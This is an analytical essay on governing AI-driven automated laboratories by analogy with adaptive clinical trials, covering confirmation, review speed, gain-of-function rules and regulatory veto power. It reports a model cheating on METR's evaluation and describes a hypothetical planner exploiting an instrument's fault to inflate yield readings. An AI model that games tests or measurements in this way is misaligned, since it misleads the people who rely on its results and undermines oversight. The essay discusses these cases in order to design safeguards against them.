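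An invented hypothesis also needs a test that fits it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for the field, describes an automated laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds. Later analysis showed that many were more orderly versions of known materials, that the software's analysis of their structures did not meet expert standards, and that one compound had been in the training data. The robots had worked properly, but nobody had independently checked whether the materials were new, so a limit on false positives would not have helped.

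A laboratory can't copy a trial's fixed list of arms, but it can review each addition and confirm results separately, as trials do, as long as the confirmation tests what the laboratory claims.

### A planner that can exploit its measure

The adaptation rule in a trial is usually a short formula, like the 12-point rule in the invented trial. Unlike a formula, a capable AI planner might find a way to make a useless drug look 12 points better.

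In June 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it estimated 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

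METR already had a rule for choosing among these figures, because its standard method counts cheating as failure. It still considers none of them robust. A fixed rule prevents an evaluator from picking the most convenient figure, but it can't show how well the model would have done without cheating.

A defender of the comparison could reply that the sponsor of a trial has always been a clever party with a stake in the result. Trials use blinding and outside committees partly because people can influence a measurement, even without meaning to. A capable AI planner is therefore more like a sponsor than like an adaptation rule, and the laboratory should not let it control the final measurement.

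Suppose the laboratory estimates yield from how much light a sample absorbs, and the planner finds a colored additive that absorbs the same light. The additive will pass the screen, and it will also pass confirmation with new reactions and coded samples if the laboratory uses the same instrument. Weighing the purified product would expose the mistake. The planner can make this mistake without intending to deceive anyone, because a search for high readings can find an instrument's faults as easily as good additives. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* recommends checking high-consequence actions against measurements the agent doesn't control.

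Logs are a weaker safeguard. Even with logs and code, the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested was least accurate, at 70%, when judging whether a system had reported only its best results.

The objection is correct that an AI planner is not a formula. This difference is a reason to apply the separation of roles used in clinical trials more strictly, by requiring independent measurement as well as an independent committee.

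### Reviews every two weeks, batches every two hours

RECOVERY's committee could meet every two weeks, which is fast for a trial. A laboratory that finished a batch of 150 reactions every two hours would complete 168 batches, or 25,200 reactions, between meetings. Many campaigns are slower, and GPT-5's took six months. But *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that traditional laboratory safety rules assume a person is there to use judgment and intervene at critical moments.

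A threshold fixed in advance is as statistically valid when results take a minute as when they take a month, and software can apply it. FDA's E20 draft already calls for sponsors to build pre-specified algorithms into the randomization system, so that the system can change the treatment arms or the odds of assignment with little involvement from the sponsor.

Judgment is harder to speed up. Reviews could take place whenever the planner wants to do something risky, instead of on fixed dates. *PUDA* suggests that an agent could draft a protocol and wait for a person's approval before steps such as heating a reactor or applying a voltage. This works only if such requests are rare. At 1,800 reactions a day, a reviewer gets 18 requests if one reaction in 100 needs approval, but 360 if one in five does. At one request every 80 seconds of an eight-hour shift, she will probably stop reading them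 carefully.

Fast experiments also lack a protection that trials get from being slow and expensive. A sponsor can't quietly run 50 confirmatory trials and report the best one, but someone experimenting on an AI model can easily do the equivalent. For *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test of whether a number mentioned beforehand pulls a model's estimates towards it, varying the model, the instructions and other details. The results ranged from a strong pull towards the number to a strong push away from it. A limit on attempts, enforced by software that the planner can't change, therefore matters more in a fast campaign than in a trial.

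*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* proposes that an agent's freedom should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and should grow only as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Software could approve small mixtures of harmless ingredients at any hour, while riskier ones would wait for a person's approval. This would slow the laboratory down, but only for experiments where a mistake could be serious.

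### A valid experiment can still do harm

Most of the invented plan guards against false conclusions. A laboratory could use the same concurrent controls, fixed test and separate confirmation to search for changes that would help a virus spread. Even if it followed its plan perfectly, its conclusions would be dangerous because they were true.

Trials protect patients from harm by other means. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and patients consent to take part. FDA's E20 draft calls for consent forms to cover possible adaptations. Early trials of a drug also use an adaptation rule to limit how quickly doctors may raise the dose, not to test whether the drug works. In one common scheme, three patients receive a dose, and the next three get a higher one if nobody has a severe side effect. If one patient does, three more receive the same dose, and doctors raise it only if none of those three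 has one. If a dose causes severe side effects in half the people who take it, doctors go beyond it only about 17% of the time.

A chemistry laboratory could copy the way trials start with low doses by making each new mixture in a tiny volume first and scaling up only if it stays cool. Consent is harder to copy, because the risks of a trial fall mainly on people who have agreed to them, whereas a virus that escaped from a laboratory could infect people who had never heard of the experiment. Some experiments therefore need outside review or a ban, however well designed they are.

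A US policy of 20 July 2026 contains rules of this kind. In its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means research with a biological agent, such as a virus or a toxin, that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

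- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

If a proposal could lead to one of these outcomes, an independent body must review it before an agency funds it, within 90 days where practicable. If a funded project may meet the same criterion, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The researcher and the institution can lose eligibility for federal life sciences funds for up to five years for failing to recognize and report such research. The policy also bars federal funding for research involving countries, institutions or individuals that the government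 lists as of concern.

The government describes the new definitions as a shift from lists to risks. That suits an AI planner, which might propose an organism that isn't on any list. But software can't check for these outcomes as easily as it checks the volume of a container. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which someone has to judge.

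The policy treats work on computers more leniently. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. It does apply when a proposal includes plans to make such an agent and it would meet the definition. An AI planner could therefore design a dangerous virus without breaching the policy, although a published design might help someone else build it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor AI in biology.

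Rules based on hazards can also block useful work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Reviewers can weigh the benefits of countermeasure research under the policy, but they will still have to make difficult choices.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says controls should be proportionate to risk, so a system that summarizes papers needs fewer than one that orders materials and runs experiments. It also says the controls should cover tools, purchasing and equipment, because a model that seems safe can become dangerous when connected to them. A hazard rule for the invented laboratory would therefore have to cover what the planner can order as well as what it can mix.

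### Who could refuse what

Drug companies follow the FDA's non-binding advice on adaptive designs largely because the agency can refuse to approve their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The power to refuse approval also encourages good behavior in general, since a company that upsets the regulator may have trouble with its next drug. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies lack a similar motive, because rich ones can treat fines as a routine expense.

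No single body has this power over an AI campaign, but several could refuse something narrower.

| Who | What they could refuse | What they could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Research funder | Money | Campaigns with other funding |
| AI company | Access to its model | Use of models that people can download |
| Supplier or laboratory for hire | Materials or robot time | Operators who go elsewhere or have their own |
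| Journal | Publication | Results that a company uses privately |
| Drug regulator | Approval of a drug the campaign finds | The campaign itself |

The funder's power is limited. Institutions that receive no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the American policy, although ignoring it may affect their eligibility for later funding. The United States Government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would require further legislation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reported in November 2026 that a working group would explore measures for privately funded research.

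Screening by suppliers could cover private campaigns too, because every physical experiment needs materials and equipment. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* notes that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. It describes a proposal, modeled on self-regulation by companies that make DNA, for laboratories for hire to check who their customers are and form a security consortium. Supplier screening is still largely voluntary, so a refused customer can try another supplier. If each of five suppliers independently refuses a dangerous order 80% of the time, a customer who tries all five has about a 67% chance of finding one that accepts it.

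The US government has also gained some influence over AI models themselves. Jones Day describes an executive order of June 2026 that provides for government access to certain advanced models up to 30 days before their release to selected partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes such vetting, says that models have been withheld and re-released under unknown standards, and that this may amount to an "FDA for AI" in practice. But approving a model is different from approving each campaign that a laboratory later runs with it.

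Outside evaluators have even less power. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of METR's conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. By contrast, a drug company that withheld its trial results from FDA could not expect approval.

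Carpenter and Ezell explain that approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the company, see that tests are taking place, and measure familiar kinds of harm, such as liver damage. They think the most advanced AI models fit these conditions poorly. They also point out that regulation created some of these conditions, for instance by making companies register drugs under study. An automated campaign in a physical laboratory may fit the conditions better than an AI model does, because it has an address, an operator and deliveries of materials. A government could require registration of automated campaigns that use hazardous materials, but experiments carried out entirely on computers would be much harder to find.

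The lack of a veto weakens the comparison more than any other difference. A laboratory looking for better yields has its own reasons to avoid false positives, as online platforms often do. It has less reason to prevent harm to other people, and a plan fixed in advance won't prevent that harm if nobody can stop the laboratory from ignoring the plan.

### Discovery as an exploratory trial

Most AI campaigns search for something new, so the looser rules for exploratory trials may suit them better than those for confirmatory trials. FDA's E20 draft describes an exploratory trial that raises the dose in steps, where a statistical model recommends the next dose but doctors also consider side effects too mild to count as a reason to stop. The draft also accepts that the sponsor's own experts may need to help with interim decisions in exploratory trials, which it generally discourages in confirmatory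 ones. If a laboratory had to justify every batch to an outside committee, its experiments with harmless chemicals would face stricter rules than some trials on people.

This objection is largely right about the search itself. But that leniency relies on a separate confirmatory trial, which scientific discovery often lacks, as in the materials case.

Unconfirmed results do more damage when one AI system builds on another's work. In the invented plan, the screen produces 28 hits, 10 of them false. If a second planner combined the unconfirmed hits in pairs, only about 40% of the pairs would contain two additives that work. A planner can reasonably use an unconfirmed hit to choose its own next batch. But the hit should meet the confirmatory standard before the laboratory publishes it as a discovery or passes it to another system as a fact.

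Exploratory trials are much stricter about harm. The first people to take a new drug usually start with a very low dose because nobody yet knows what it will do to them, and their trial is far too small to show whether the drug works. An AI search that copied this approach would let the planner choose freely among safe experiments, but would set the tightest limits on quantities and hazards at the start, when people know least about what the search might produce.
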